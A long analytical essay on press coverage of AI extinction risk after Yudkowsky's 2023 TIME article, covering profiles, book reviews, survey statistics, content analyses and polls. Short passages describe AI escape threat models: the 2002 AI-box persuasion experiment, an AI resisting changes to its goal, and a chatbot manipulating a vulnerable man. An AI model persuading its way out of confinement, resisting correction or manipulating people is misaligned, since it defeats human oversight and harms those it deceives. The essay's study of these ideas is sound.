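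In October Metz said that a machine could obviously do great harm, but that a brick could just as obviously fall on his head when he leaves his house. He asked for the probability that AI would kill him that day. Taylor made a rough estimate by supposing that superintelligence arrives on a random day in the next hundred years, which makes the chance that it arrives today about 1 in 36,500. If it then has a 10% chance of killing everybody, today's risk is about 1 in 365,000. About 40,000 of 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, a daily risk of roughly 1 in 3 million, so on Taylor's assumptions AI is the bigger danger even today.

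Metz objected that, unlike a brick, this AI may not exist. Davis and Vassar replied that a brick falling just as he steps outside is hypothetical too. They were right about the logic, but Taylor's figure depends on superintelligence being certain to arrive within a century, which Metz doubted. He also observed that the movement had been saying the same thing since 2008 and applying it to each new technology. Taylor partly agreed. She thought researchers should study how far today's models pursue their own goals rather than assume that a general theory describes them.

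The two sides disagreed less about the comparison to religion than the August article suggests. Metz said that people inside the movement made the comparison themselves but got upset when he printed it from an outsider. Davis had made it in his diary at 17. He agreed that it is "religion-like" for members to debate what Yudkowsky's essays really mean, and Taylor agreed that the essays have mystical passages. But Davis objected that anyone can open the essays and check whether they appeal to reasoning and experiments or to revelation.

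Late in the conversation Davis said that an effort to make people saner had turned into a "doomsday cult", though he added that "doomsday is still real". Metz asked him three times why it had become a doomsday cult. Davis said he was terrified of seeing the phrase in print without the rest. The transcript comes from Davis, who had a grievance, but it supports his concern on this point, because Metz kept asking about the group and not the danger.

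### Is the movement the story?

Reporters have a good reason to cover the movement, because the public has an interest in knowing about its influence and funding whether or not its fears are justified. In his profile of Altman, Metz wrote that Yudkowsky and his writings had played key roles in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind, and that people who shared his fears worked inside many of the leading laboratories. The Washington Post reported that the investor Peter Thiel gave MIRI $1.6 million in its early years, and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave it about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. Andrew Marantz's New Yorker feature, *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024), is also concerned with power and appeared under the question "Who will decide our fate?"

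Forum writers complain that such coverage replaces checking the argument. Davis told Metz that "The sociological lens is valid" but was only part of the story. A commenter under ZMD's interview called Metz a "scoundrel" who would use any cooperation against his sources. Many rationalists refuse to talk to Metz because they accuse him of exposing the identity of the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, a site popular with the movement. Metz called their refusal "cult-like behavior". Their refusal makes him more dependent on former members and critics, which is likely to produce more of the coverage rationalists dislike.

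Metz's profile of Altman supports the complaint. Metz spends several sentences on Yudkowsky's influence and appearance, calling him "the hat guy", and none on why he thinks AI would kill anyone. He then reports Altman's opinion that effective altruists exaggerate the dangers, so readers get a verdict on an argument they have not seen. Kushner's piece is a counterexample, because he used biography to explain a premise. Personal details other than appearance, such as a record of failed predictions, can also help readers who cannot judge a technical argument decide how far to trust the person making it.

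### Reviews of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky at first resisted Roose's request for a profile, arguing that rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped to recruit readers to his cause. He also had a book to promote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Soares joked that Yudkowsky had written 300% of it and that he himself had written "another negative 200%".

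Reviewers now had a text written for outsiders, which no journalist had in 2023. In February 2024, the Guardian Weekly was still explaining who Yudkowsky was. *Robot Wars* (Lamont, 2024) called him an "academic", which he has never been, and the magazine said he gave humanity five years. On Bankless he had mentioned both three years and fifteen, and said he didn't know.

The Spectator explained how an AI confined to a computer would get help, a step that the 2023 features had skipped. It described a 2002 experiment in which a person played an AI over an online chat and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. At least two gatekeepers gave in. The article then described a man in New Jersey who died after a chatbot persuaded him to travel to meet it. His case shows that software can manipulate a vulnerable person, but not that it could do the same to a whole population.

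Other reviewers considered Yudkowsky's record. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that he had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that one can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The failed forecast seems a good reason to trust his confidence less and look harder at his reasons. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, a second Spectator piece, took him seriously because of his part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The New Zealand Listener objected that the warning was not original, since science fiction had been giving it for more than a century, usually with a happier ending.

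Reviewers still left out the book's conditions, even though they could quote it. New Statesman (2025) described Yudkowsky as "rejecting the possibility that AI could ever be aligned", although he has always said that it is possible in principle. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* was the most hostile review, but it was more accurate about this. It called the book propaganda for a movement that wants to replace humanity with a new species. It also accused its authors of dishonesty starting on the cover, because they really mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future. The title does omit that condition, much as a newspaper headline might, but "dishonesty" is too strong because the book states it inside.

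The change in Yudkowsky's standing is clearest at the New York Times. In 2023 Metz called him "a self-described AI researcher", and in 2025 Roose called him "a central figure in modern AI history" who had more or less invented the field of AI safety. Roose estimated the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent and saw essentially no chance of a treaty, but he thought Yudkowsky and Soares might deserve credit for "putting their cards on the table".

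Metz may have expected to write that profile himself. Davis says that Metz emailed him on 2 September to say he was profiling Yudkowsky for the Times and to ask for help with fact-checking. The profile came out ten days later under Roose's name. Davis suspected that Yudkowsky would talk to Roose but not to Metz, and Metz answered "No comment." Roose had been meeting Yudkowsky for months by then, so the two Times reporters may just have been pursuing the same man. If Davis is right, Yudkowsky had become important enough to influence which reporter profiled him.

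His publisher also used the earlier coverage in its biography of him, which cites his place on TIME's list and describes him as one of seven "thought leaders" in the Washington Post's guide to AI's factions. The Post had listed him under "AI Doomers".

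## How much coverage of extinction risk came from Yudkowsky

Before Yudkowsky's article appeared on 29 March 2023, readers of the American press could have learned about extinction risk without seeing his name. TIME had run "Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever", by Otto Barten, who campaigns on the subject, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Overton Window widens* reproduces a passage in which they use instrumental convergence to explain why an AI might gather resources, and add that it would probably resist attempts to change its goal. Their article gave readers a premise that Yudkowsky's left out.

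### What the press had already printed

In Vox, Sigal Samuel came closest to Yudkowsky's demand. She argued that because catastrophic AI, unlike the nuclear bomb, did not exist yet, people could "just … not build the doom machine" or at least slow down. Her colleague Kelsey Piper asked whether the world was racing toward an AI catastrophe. Elon Musk told a summit in Dubai that AI was one of the biggest risks to civilisation and should be regulated, as aircraft, cars and medicines are. Fox News reported an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had once expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable".

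These warnings were milder than Yudkowsky's. The passages on the list contain no prediction that everyone will almost certainly die and no proposal to enforce a ban by war. Bill Gates even wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than it had been a few months earlier. Yudkowsky's TIME article therefore added his near-certainty and his remedy to a subject that was already in print.

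The British press had covered extinction risk from AI for much longer. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk", which covers extinction and comparably permanent disasters. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear rise from around 2017. The names she repeatedly came across were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, Stephen Hawking, Musk and, in 2023, Hinton. Hawking had said in 2017 that the real risk was competence, not malice, which is close to Yudkowsky's "It doesn't hate you". Nerlich credits Bostrom with the paperclip thought experiment and does not mention Yudkowsky.

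Nerlich's method probably understates how often Yudkowsky appeared in the coverage. A search for "existential risk" favours people who use the phrase. Rees helped found a Cambridge centre with the phrase in its name, while Yudkowsky more often writes that everyone will die. Nerlich says that when she began drafting, she knew the word "alignment" only from car tyres. She had followed science news for years, so the central term of Yudkowsky's field cannot have been common in the newspapers she read.

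### One survey result in transit

The most widely repeated number that spring came from a 2022 survey of AI experts by the research group AI Impacts. In one question, the group asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The columnist Ezra Klein quoted the question in full in the New York Times and reported that "the median reply was 10 percent."

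The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A median of 10% means that at least half the experts answered 10% or more, and at least half answered 10% or less. The other answers can vary widely without changing the median. Five experts who answer 0, 1, 10, 50 and 90 percent have a median of 10% and an average of about 30%, while five who answer 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 percent have the same median and an average of 6%. A LessWrong commenter who was "pretty sure" that no expert put the risk below 1% could not have inferred that from the median.

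Klein's sentence also omits the number of respondents. If a survey goes to 1,000 people and 150 of them answer a particular question, 75 answers of 10% or more are enough to produce a median of 10%. Those 75 people are 7.5% of the people asked. The 850 who didn't answer might have given similar answers, or they might have ignored the survey because the subject seemed silly to them.

The wording began to shift in Klein's own column. He quoted the whole question, but then asked whether readers would work on a technology they thought had "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity", leaving out disempowerment, which people could survive.

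By the time the figure reached television it had become an image. A guest on NBC asked viewers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when "50% of the engineers that built the airplane" say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. The arithmetic is nearly right, since half the respondents did answer 10% or more. Most of the rest has changed:

| | Survey question, as Klein quoted it | Television version |
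|---|---|---|
| Who answers | AI experts who took part in a survey | Engineers who built this aeroplane |
| What they judge | Future advanced AI | A finished machine |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Everyone dies |
| When | No date | The passenger is about to board |

The first row matters most. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from tests and the record of earlier planes. No such record existed for superintelligent AI, so the experts were making guesses, however well informed. A viewer who had never heard of the survey would reasonably conclude that half of the people building chatbots thought their current product might kill everyone. By the definitions used for the news reports on the TIME article, Klein's question about wiping out humanity is a simplification and the aeroplane comparison is a distortion, though an honest speaker looking for a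 vivid example could easily have made it.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology coverage, attacked the use of the survey in *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023). Weiss-Blatt wrote that "The AI Dilemma", a presentation associated with the technology critic Tristan Harris, frightened people with "dubious survey stats". The survey's 10% figure reached a mass audience without any visible help from Yudkowsky, who would have thought it absurdly low.

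### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics had signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the May statement was so short because its signatories did not agree about what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Yudkowsky had proposed specific measures two months earlier, and much of the reporting on him was about how he wanted to enforce them. The May statement contained no enforcement proposals for reporters to quote. It was also a better news story, because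 the people warning of extinction were now the ones building the technology.

Their position made critics suspicious too. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sara Goudarzi reported similar doubts. Her editor, John Mecklin, told CJR that scientists disagreed significantly about whether a machine superintelligence would ever exist. He still thought the warnings would be useful if they made governments take the technology's downsides seriously. Bender's suspicion is harder to apply to Yudkowsky, who had no AI product to sell and wanted the signatories' companies to stop their largest training runs.

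Within ten days of the May statement, British newspapers reported that an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak thought AI could be powerful enough in two years to kill many people. The Times ran a headline about a summit to rein in "existential" AI risk. The statement probably did more than the TIME article to make extinction a respectable subject for officials, but this is an impression from a few articles.

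### What the content analyses counted

A content analysis sorts a large set of articles into fixed categories and counts the articles in each. Two such studies cover the months around ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares articles from before and after the launch, and *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorts British headlines. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classifies the risks in news from 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, uses different categories for six countries. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied three newspapers on three continents, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their results.

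| Study | News examined | Dates | Place of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in English | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | No ranking; about 1.9% of articles mention AGI, both before and after ChatGPT |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | January to May 2023 | No separate category; "impending danger" is the largest of six themes, at 37% |
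| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles that report negative impacts of AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | Fifth of six categories, at 7.24% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles that report negative impacts of AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | Part of a wider category that is fourth of seven in the United States (20.1%) and Britain (18.9%) |
| University of Manchester | The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo | June 2020 to September 2023 | No ranking |

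#### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that recognises "semantic frames", which are standard situations with standard roles. For example, in a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the program labels the situation as a warning and the artists as the speaker. The team ran it on 49,120 sentences that mention AI and picked out the frames connected with danger, including risk, attack, theft and killing.

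Coverage rose from an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold. (The increase is given as tenfold in the paper's abstract.) The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings tripled as a share of all frames. Articles that mentioned danger therefore went from roughly 50 a month to 377. Had their share stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 317. So about four fifths of the increase came from newspapers writing more about AI in general, and a fifth from a larger share of their articles mentioning danger.

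Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of that change came from practical worries, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but broad, unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences. A reader who saw an unexplained phrase like "the dangers of AI" might have thought of extinction or of losing a job.

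The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appeared in 15 articles before ChatGPT and 100 after, almost the same proportion of the articles in each period, which the researchers had not expected. That is harder to reconcile with a wave of extinction stories. But mentions of AGI are only a rough measure of extinction coverage, since a reporter can write that AI may kill everyone without using the term.

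#### Where extinction ranks among the risks

For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find, summarise and categorise negative impacts in 42,853 articles about AI. Of the 16,312 articles that described negative impacts, half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24% of those describing negative impacts and just under 3% of the total. That category includes loss of control and AI-driven nuclear war as well as extinction, so the share for extinction alone must be smaller.

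The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The researchers began with twelve categories and kept the six that GPT-4o could recognise reliably enough. They checked a sample by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of the impacts in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from retrieving nearly three quarters of the articles they wanted.

In the six-country study, the figure that includes extinction is almost three times as high, although the researchers collected the news in much the same way and over the same period. The figure is higher because Allaham and colleagues used a published scheme that groups AI pursuing its own goals with AI that is merely unreliable or hard to understand. An article about a chatbot's poor safeguards therefore counts in the same category as one about the end of humanity. A writer can cite 20% to argue that the press was obsessed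 with extinction, or 7% or 3% to argue that it barely noticed.

Both studies suggest that right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction more. In the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets raised existential risks in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Within the wider category, right-leaning American outlets described AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones described how easily people could get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Fox News and the New York Post were among the first to report on the TIME article. This fits the pattern, but a difference of about two percentage points is hardly enough to predict it.

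#### British headlines by month

Roe and Perkins read every headline themselves and developed their themes as they read. Their largest theme, "impending danger", includes both a Daily Mail headline about robots and "a quarter of jobs" and one in The Independent about Musk's fear of "annihilation". They did not count the extinction headlines separately. Only 13% of headlines described something good that AI could do, but another 26% explained a product or what AI was. Unlike the studies of whole articles, theirs found little difference between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

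Their monthly totals are the most useful evidence on timing. The newspapers ran 38 of these headlines in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. The largest increase came in February, when Google and Microsoft were presenting rivals to ChatGPT. Bankless didn't release its interview until February 20. April's 40% rise followed both the TIME article and the pause letter, and the totals can't be used to separate their effects. The totals also cover all headlines about AI, not just the frightening ones.

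Magalhães and Smit, who did not rank the risks, found that all three newspapers treated AI as unavoidable but left open where it would lead, and that all three compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thought this sense of inevitability served the big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who had long called for "radical resistance" to the way companies were developing AI.

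### Did the media promote the doomsayers?

Weiss-Blatt made almost the opposite complaint in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published two weeks after the TIME article, arguing that mass media were making "AI doomerism" mainstream. Tabloids had always run headlines about psychotic chatbots, she wrote, but now the New York Times and TIME were doing the same. She held Altman, Harris and Yudkowsky mainly responsible. She argued that Altman's fears were marketing for OpenAI, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and that Harris and Yudkowsky's product was the panic itself.

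She described the TIME article loosely. She put its sentence about destroying a rogue data centre beside the headline of a New York Times essay, as if that headline were the title of Yudkowsky's piece. She also summed up his proposal as "data centers should be bombed", leaving out the treaty. Although she was criticising sensational coverage, her summary was more sensational than most of the news reports.

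The counts support part of her charge, since coverage did become more fearful after ChatGPT. But extinction was a minor theme, and articles about the harms of AI were about seven times as likely to mention societal risks as existential ones. In a later Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites the fact that 13% of British headlines were positive as a sign of gloom, but doesn't mention that a quarter were neutral explanations.

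Her better evidence is about readers. A Guardian writer reported that his article on the worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. The worst-case article's headline quoted Yudkowsky: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." A Financial Times essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website on the day it was published. Content analyses don't measure these differences in readership because they give every article equal weight. If 7% of articles concern extinction and each has five times as many readers as an ordinary one, they account for about 27% of all reading. The Guardian's ratio comes from a single pair of articles and may be unusual, but any ratio above one would make extinction's share of reading larger than its share of articles.

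Freethink also reports her complaint that reporters leave out where the warnings come from. She wants them to name the rationalist and effective altruist movements and their biggest donors: the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried before his conviction. The complaint is fair for the short news reports on the TIME article, since none of them explained what LessWrong was. It is much less true of the long features, several of which gave the movement so much space that they had little left for its argument.

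Three years later, Weiss-Blatt (2026) was still objecting. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehods And False Balance*, she criticised a documentary for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky, whom she described as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". But the charge of false balance applies only when the evidence strongly favours one side. Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies had by then publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, so the film could have used a better-credentialed pessimist without changing the balance of opinion.

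People who wanted the warning heard also worried that it had attracted attention too early. If dangerous AI was still twenty years away, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look foolish just as the real danger approached. Others replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by then that nobody would laugh. The answer to them was that people would stop listening precisely because the products were impressive and seemed harmless.

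The counts are not enough to settle this, because they leave out how soon each article says the danger will arrive. They suggest that most readers saw the warning only as one risk among many or as an unexplained "danger". That would make the warning less embarrassing if no disaster came, but it would also leave readers less able to understand one. Freethink reports that the mood later shifted from threat towards opportunity, which may be the start of the feared backlash. For some writers it had begun by late 2023, when TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*.

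### What the counts cannot show about one man

Commentators have credited the change to different causes. TheWrap names the letters calling for pauses and the interviews on *60 Minutes*. CJR attributes the growing number of warnings largely to tools such as ChatGPT. Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt's review of the year, describes claims spreading from the mass media through lobbyists to politicians. In Britain, some claims moved from politicians to the media instead, since Rees sits in the House of Lords and had helped write a report there on extreme risks before ChatGPT existed.

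The counts can't show which of these accounts is right, because they measure subjects and words rather than people. Ryazanov and colleagues found more quotation and more mentions of leaders after ChatGPT's launch, but did not look at who was speaking. They also warn that they cannot establish what caused the changes. They split their year at the launch, so the TIME article appeared two thirds of the way through their second period, which groups together everything from December to May. Their sample excludes TIME, the New York Times and all podcasts.

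Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before ChatGPT's release. By the time Yudkowsky's article came out, Fox had begun publishing a lot of AI news and needed material. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT created the demand for AI stories and Yudkowsky met some of it.

Ryazanov and colleagues describe a 2019 study of thirty years of British and American AI coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space. In another study, the journalist Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles. With so few people being cited and writing the articles, one person could plausibly influence the coverage, though both studies came before the events of 2023.

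In her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) asks who promoted the idea of AI as an existential risk in the British press. She read selected articles closely instead of counting them, partly because her trial run showed that articles with the right keywords often mentioned the subject only in passing. The trial run also showed that a single event could dominate the headlines for months. Her articles stop on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement. Roe and Perkins stopped on the same day and Ryazanov and colleagues one day later, so three of the closest studies of that spring almost entirely miss the coverage of its most prominent warning.

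Even an accurate count of articles that name Yudkowsky would miss his indirect influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that Elon Musk had clearly read a good deal of the forum and was strongly influenced by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Habryka thinks owed much to the forum. Habryka was raising money when he said this, but if he is right, some of the warnings that reached the press through Musk and Bostrom began partly with Yudkowsky. A count of names would also go wrong on some coverage that Yudkowsky clearly caused, such as Fox's report on the TIME article, whose headline names only Musk.

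## Polls and experiments on readers

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to reduce extinction risk by informing the public, questioned Americans before and after showing them news items about AI. One item was Yudkowsky's TIME article. This study seems to be the only published test of the article on readers. The observatory lists the article under a third headline, "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down", which TIME may have written for search engines.

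### The test of the TIME article

The observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It tested seven items, each on a separate group of 50 adults. A second post about the study gives the total as 300, but seven groups of 50 make 350. Participants ranked three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They then read or watched their item and answered again. The observatory counted a participant's awareness as higher if AI had joined their list or moved up it.

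| Item | Higher awareness | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk | Rise in mean concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
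| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article raised the estimate of extinction risk the most. On the other two measures it did about as well as the television interviews with Russell and Marcus, well-known AI researchers arguing for a pause. His bluntness doesn't seem to have put people off here, though some forum users had feared it would.

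An average can rise by 11 points because everyone moves a little or because a few people move a lot. In a group of 50, six people going from 5% to 97% would raise it that much. The observatory suspected that a few large jumps explained the CNN and Fox averages, since the medians for those items barely moved. Yudkowsky's article was not among the items with the smallest changes in the median, so its effect was probably more widespread.

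The observatory concluded that reputable outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in TIME, CNN, CNBC and The Economist, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The two TIME articles don't fit this explanation well, because one raised the estimate nearly three times as much as the other.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice without reading about extinction in between. Participants who had just read that AI will kill everyone could add "AI" to a list of possible causes without being much persuaded, just as people who had read about asteroids would presumably have added asteroids. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. They answered the second time right after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week.

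The groups were also small. The 48% for Yudkowsky's article is 24 of 50 people, and the 52% for The Economist is 26 of 50. The margin of error for a group that size is about 14 points either way, and even the gap between Yudkowsky's article and the Fox items falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, which is true of the overall rise but not of the ranking of the seven items.

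The observatory wanted awareness to rise, so it had a reason to present any increase as a success. Its director, Otto Barten, also co-wrote the other TIME article in the test. That article did worse than Yudkowsky's and had one of the two smallest effects on the estimate, so there is no sign that he favoured his own work.

The Existential Risk Observatory reported participants' views on a moratorium in its second post. Averaged over the groups, the share who said AI companies should pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the companies was highest, at 54%, in the CNN and CNBC groups, whose items had argued for a pause.

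Yudkowsky's readers tied with CNN's for the largest increase in how likely they were to vote in a referendum on the pause, at 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the scale measures turnout, not support, so readers who had come to oppose the pause could also have moved up it. The questions did not cover an indefinite ban or airstrikes, so the study provides little evidence of how readers received his own proposal.

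Before seeing any item, 12.3% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from about 6.9% in an earlier round in December 2022. The observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but the new figure is 178% of the old one, so the growth was 78%, or 5.4 percentage points. The observatory thought coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase, and at least 80% of each group had heard of the chatbot. In a later post, Otto Barten put awareness at 24% and described it as "robustly rising", though he thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

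### Experiments with a control group

Emily Bender and other critics complain that stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. The best experiments on these stories tested that complaint. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

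Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which keeps researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They assigned participants to a control group, which saw no headlines, or to one of three groups that saw five headlines with short introductions. One of these groups read about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

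The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. However, Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, of which three or four should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

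Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe. They also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of present harms, which is strange because extinction would be far worse than losing jobs. Perhaps many of them did not take the extreme outcome literally. Readers of a short news report may likewise treat extinction as one more problem with AI.

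In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems. That reasonably summarizes how individuals responded, but a person can rate every danger as serious without giving anything up, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

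The headlines were much shorter than the TIME article and had nothing like its passage about a child's first tooth, so the article may well affect readers more strongly. Nobody seems to have tested the TIME article against a control group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which AI experts each received one of four texts at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that avoids the subject of extinction. Comparing a warning with an ordinary article about AI separates the effect of the warning from the effect of merely thinking about AI.

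### Polls in the spring of 2023

Many Americans were worried about AI before Yudkowsky reached a large audience. In a January 2023 poll, 55% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015 (Monmouth University, 2023).

On 3 April, five days after the TIME article, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. In the same poll, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The pause question mentioned the letter's thousand signatories and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents had just read this warning when they were asked about extinction.

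People complained about this, and a few days later YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens. This time it asked about extinction before asking about the pause, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions had probably not mattered much.

The second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Fewer people were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about AI causing it, even though the first includes the second. YouGov thought that people are more likely to say they are concerned when the question names a cause.

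"Concerned" is also ambiguous, since people may be concerned because they think extinction is likely or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. On 14 April the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults, partly to check YouGov's findings, and 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Both polls can be right if many people find the idea alarming when a pollster raises it but seldom think about it otherwise.

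Support for a pause varied more. In its second poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% when the question also quoted critics of the letter. With about 330 people per version, those differences could easily be chance. The range was much wider across pollsters. A list by AI Impacts includes 49% for a "legally enforced" pause, 51% in the Rethink Priorities poll, whose respondents had read messages from both sides, and 80% in another YouGov poll. Only 24% of the observatory's participants said yes before seeing their item, but they could also answer "maybe".

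The pause questions were about the letter's proposal or something close to it, so the 69% figure is not evidence of support for Yudkowsky's much stricter ban.

### Opinion in 2026

The YouGov polls used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of American surveys, left such polls out because they can go badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked the same question of people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. YouGov adjusts its samples to resemble the population, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

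In all five random-sample surveys that Roser compared, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. He also cited a September 2026 poll, published as Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The 27-point difference from YouGov's 46% is not a reliable measure of how much concern has risen, because more people can agree with "could potentially threaten" than with the much stronger "will cause the end". Monmouth's wording was closer to Quinnipiac's, and its January 2023 poll found 55%. Concern has probably risen since then, but it is unclear by how much.

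Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll also chose among four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal than the six-month pause was. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, the danger that Yudkowsky's argument is about.

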